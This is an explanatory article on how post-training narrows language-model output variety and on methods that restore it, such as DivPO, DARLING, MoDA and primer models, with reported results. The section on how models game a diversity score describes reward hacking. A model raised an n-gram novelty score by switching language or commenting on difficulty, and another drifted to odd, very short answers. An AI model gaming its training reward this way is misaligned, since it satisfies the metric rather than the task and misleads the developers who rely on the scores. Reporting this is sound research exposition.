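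A model can rank bad tokens above good ones. Suppose four words could sensibly come next in a story, and the model ranks them first, second, fourth and seventh. A program that keeps only the top two words avoids every bad one but loses half of the good ones. If it keeps the top seven, it includes all the good words but also three bad ones. Losing half of the good options at each of five such points would leave only 1 in 32 of the possible good continuations.

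The second fault is that a few good tokens get nearly all the probability, while the other good tokens share a long tail with many bad ones. A higher temperature makes the whole tail more likely, including the bad tokens.

To estimate the effect of the first fault, the researchers used a language model to judge which tokens led to acceptable text, then sampled the first two tokens of each answer only from those. The average embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard method and 0.25 with no filtering. Results varied widely between requests, but the gain is notable because two tokens are a very small part of an answer.

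Banayeeanzade and colleagues call these faults the bottleneck for diversity. Their proofs cover methods that adjust or cut off the probabilities for a fixed prompt, so they don't rule out the gains from prompting. Asking for a list of five jokes, for example, changes the probabilities the model computes, because it writes the fifth joke with the first four in its context.

### Training pairs that favour rare answers

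Developers can also change the preference data. In ordinary DPO, the chosen answer in each pair is the better one. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), instead chooses a rare answer from among the good ones and pairs it with a common, low-quality one as the rejected answer.

Suppose a model suggests a name for a cat ten times. It generates "Luna" five times, "Milo" twice, "Biscuit" once and "Cat" twice. A reward model scores the first three names as good and "Cat" as poor. DivPO would pair "Biscuit" with "Cat", and training would make "Biscuit" more likely even if "Luna" had scored slightly higher.

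Two related methods train models for variety as well as quality. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) favors good answers that differ from the others. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2025) trains for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality together.

All three methods learn from pairs that developers prepare in advance, and these pairs can become outdated as the model changes. "Biscuit" was rare when the developers built the pair, but successful training may make it the model's most common output, and the old pair will still promote it. Measuring rarity during training avoids this.

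### Rewarding answers that differ from the rest of the group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed DARLING, a method that rewards answers for both diversity and quality. The model writes eight answers to the same request, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which ones have essentially the same meaning. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is that share multiplied by its quality score. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

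The table shows this for four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug".

| Joke | Quality | Share of others that differ | Reward | Trained on quality alone | Trained with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | More likely | No change |
| Second bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | More likely | No change |
| Good joke on another subject | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | Less likely | More likely |
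| Weak joke on another subject | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Less likely | Less likely |

DARLING promotes a joke that stands out only if it is also good. Li and colleagues compared it with other training methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using GPT-4o to judge the quality of the answers.

| Training | Win rate against a standard set of answers | Distinct answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% | 5.3 |
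| Quality alone | 49% | 2.1 |
| DivPO | 44% | 4.3 |
| DARLING | 55% | 5.5 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety. DARLING kept the variety and also produced the best answers, possibly because a model that tries more approaches finds more good ones. Results in competition mathematics fit this explanation. Compared with training on correctness alone, DARLING raised a small model's accuracy on the first attempt from 23% to 27%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 53% to 61%.

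Multiplying quality by diversity has the same weakness as inverse probability scaling, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If we added 10 to every score in the first table, the weak joke's reward would become 10.5, above the bug jokes' 7.3, and training would promote it. Subtracting 1 from every score would make them all negative, so standing out would increase a joke's penalty.

Two later teams used DARLING to train another model, Qwen3-8B, with less success. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found that training raised quality but slightly reduced the average distance between answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) found that variety increased, but average accuracy on general tests fell from 63% to 58% with one of the two sets of training data. Both teams were comparing DARLING with a method of their own, so they may not have got the best results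 from it, but their findings suggest that its gains depend on the model and the training data.

### Numbered roles and a minimum standard

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, lets a user switch on variety. During training, the model answers each request six times, and each time the prompt gives it a different number, such as "You are role 3". The numbers have no meaning at first. Each answer's diversity reward depends on its distance from the closest of the other five, so the model learns to answer differently in each role. Because only the closest answer counts, five identical answers earn no credit for differing from the sixth.

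An answer gets this reward only if it meets a minimum standard, which the researchers calculate from the scores of five answers by the original model:

minimum = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and α is 0.5, the minimum is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4), or 3. This minimum is fairly lenient, since the original model's answers scored 4 on average. Adding 10 to every score would also add 10 to the minimum, so this method avoids DARLING's problem with the zero point. Separate penalties discourage answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted.

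When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. Across four sets of open-ended tasks, the average embedding distance was 0.16 for the original model, 0.27 for DivPO and 0.42 for the trained model. Adding role numbers to the original model's prompt increased variety much less than training did.

The evidence on quality is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. For one of the four sets, Infinity-Chat, the "quality" figure is accuracy on general tests such as school mathematics, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers to those requests. On another set, which did measure answer quality, MoDA training raised the distance from 0.26 to 0.80 but lowered quality from 4.9 to 3.4 for the version of the model that reasons before answering. When the task was to propose a future research paper, variety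 hardly increased.

### Keeping the range of the base model

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model what to write about as well as how to answer. If most of the example stories take place in villages, the model learns to follow instructions and also to set its stories in villages. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the two lessons by treating each answer as the result of a plan:

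chance of an answer = sum over all plans of (chance of the plan × chance of the answer given that plan)

One method aims to keep the base model's range of subjects and let fine-tuning change only how the model writes about them. A separate language model first adds short tags to the base model's training text, describing things such as topic, location and characters. The base model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. During fine-tuning, the tags come between the request and the example answer, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it doesn't learn to copy the examples' narrow choice of subjects. When someone uses the finished model, it first writes tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to match.

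The researchers measured the variety of stories by the average entropy of eight features, including location, genre and imagery. Their largest base model scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was about 62% with both methods.

The method worked well against the loss of variety from imitation, which caused the largest loss in the Olmo 3 models. But the experiment stopped after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the variety would survive preference training. The largest model tested had only 2.5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. Developers also can't simply add the method to an existing model, because most of the benefit disappeared when Springer and colleagues used tags only in fine-tuning.

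### Training a second model to give ideas

Albalak and colleagues leave the chatbot unchanged and train a second model to write it a short note of advice, called a "primer", before each answer. They argue that rewarding a creative answer makes that answer more common and therefore less creative. Rewarding the primer instead should avoid this, because the same primer can lead to many different answers.

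In one example, the request was to imagine arriving in a new era as a time traveller and describe the first thing you notice. The original model described an iridescent sky and floating platforms. When the primer instructed it to focus on one object that shouldn't exist in that era, it described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

During training, the second model writes eight primers for each request, and the chatbot writes eight answers with each primer. A primer gets a higher reward if its answers are good, different from one another, different from those that other primers produce, and far from what the chatbot usually writes. The reward also favours variety among the primers, since the second model could otherwise give the same advice every time.

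The researchers then collected 64 answers to each of 100 requests, with a new primer for each answer. The average number of distinct answers per request rose from 18 to 45, while quality, as scored by a language-model judge, fell from 90.5 to 85.7 out of 100. Priming produced 22.8 distinct answers per request that passed thresholds for both quality and novelty, compared with 16.4 for a version of DARLING with an added reward for novelty.

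The same primers worked with chatbots that were not used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and quality also rose. Priming is more practical than most of the other training methods because developers can use it without access to the chatbot's internal workings. Its main drawbacks are that the second model has to write extra text for each answer and that the chatbot can't use an idea well if it lacks the skill.

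"Novel" here means different from 64 answers that the same chatbot gave without a primer. A plot that every reader knows could count as novel if the chatbot seldom uses it. Those 64 answers also never change, so obsidian tablets would still count as novel after the chatbot had written about them for a month. Albalak and colleagues suggest measuring novelty against everything the system has written so far.

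### How models game a diversity score

A diversity score counts any difference it can detect, even if readers wouldn't care about it. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to raise this score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. It got slightly fewer problems right on the first attempt than a model trained only on correctness. On open-ended requests, its answers remained good but had fewer distinct meanings than DARLING's (3.6 per request, compared with 5.5), so some of the extra variety was paraphrase.

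Measures of meaning can reward oddity instead. Albalak and colleagues trained a chatbot directly on a reward for quality, variety and distance from its usual answers. When they increased the number of answers per request in training from 8 to 64, this distance rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but quality fell from 77 to 69 and the number of distinct answers fell from 33 to 25. The model had replaced its usual pattern with a new one. Its answers also became very short. For the time-travel request, it wrote a single line about neon and advertisements.

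A quality threshold helps keep variety useful. In MoDA, rewarding variety alone made accuracy collapse in the varied mode. However, the threshold depends on a reward model, and in *Beyond Correctness*, standard reward models did little better than chance at picking the more creative of two texts. A threshold based on one may therefore block nonsense but also reject some good experimental writing.

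Even methods that pass these tests can fail to preserve variety in deeper patterns. A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, examined the emotional arc of stories (how the mood rises and falls) and their type of opening. Both became less varied even when the training included techniques to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the reward contains hidden preferences for certain patterns, which training amplifies. Most diversity measures would rate a story set in Baghdad and another set on a space station as very different, even if both began with someone waking up and moved from grief to hope.

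*Forty Shades of Blue* includes an example of the strange similarities that can remain under MoDA. The researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in their titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

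### Whose idea of variety?

Restoring useful variety requires someone to choose which differences matter. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without saying which properties of a story are worth preserving. In Springer and colleagues' method, developers make that choice through tags, before the base model is trained. The researchers recommend tagging any property that developers want to vary and that a request leaves open. A novelist might care more about the narrator's voice than about the location. Prompting is a weaker remedy, but it lets her ask for five versions with different narrators.

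Variety is harmful when it changes facts. A chatbot shouldn't offer several birthdays for Einstein or a different dose of medicine each time someone asks. MoDA handles this by giving ordinary answers when the prompt contains no role number, though a user or program still has to decide which mode a request needs. The request for a book is difficult because it has many correct answers, but a book that seldom appears in such lists isn't one of them.

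Sometimes variety benefits people other than the user. Li and colleagues asked a model four times for one website to try first when buying a leather wallet. It originally said Amazon every time. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. A shopper who asks once sees only one name either way and may have been happy with Amazon, so most of the benefit would go to the smaller shops.

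None of these experiments measured whether people who use a chatbot repeatedly are more satisfied when its outputs are more varied. Zhang and colleagues' raters judged how different two outputs were, and the other tests relied mainly on classifiers, embeddings and language-model judges. A direct test would give people either the ordinary or the more varied version for several weeks, then compare how much the two groups enjoyed the later stories or jokes as well as the first.

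Such a test might also show that random variety isn't enough for a person who asks repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot knows ten equally good jokes and picks one at random each day. Someone who asks on five days has a 70% chance of hearing a repeat. With 50 jokes, the chance is still about 19%. If the chatbot kept a record of the jokes it had told that person, five jokes would be enough to avoid a repeat.
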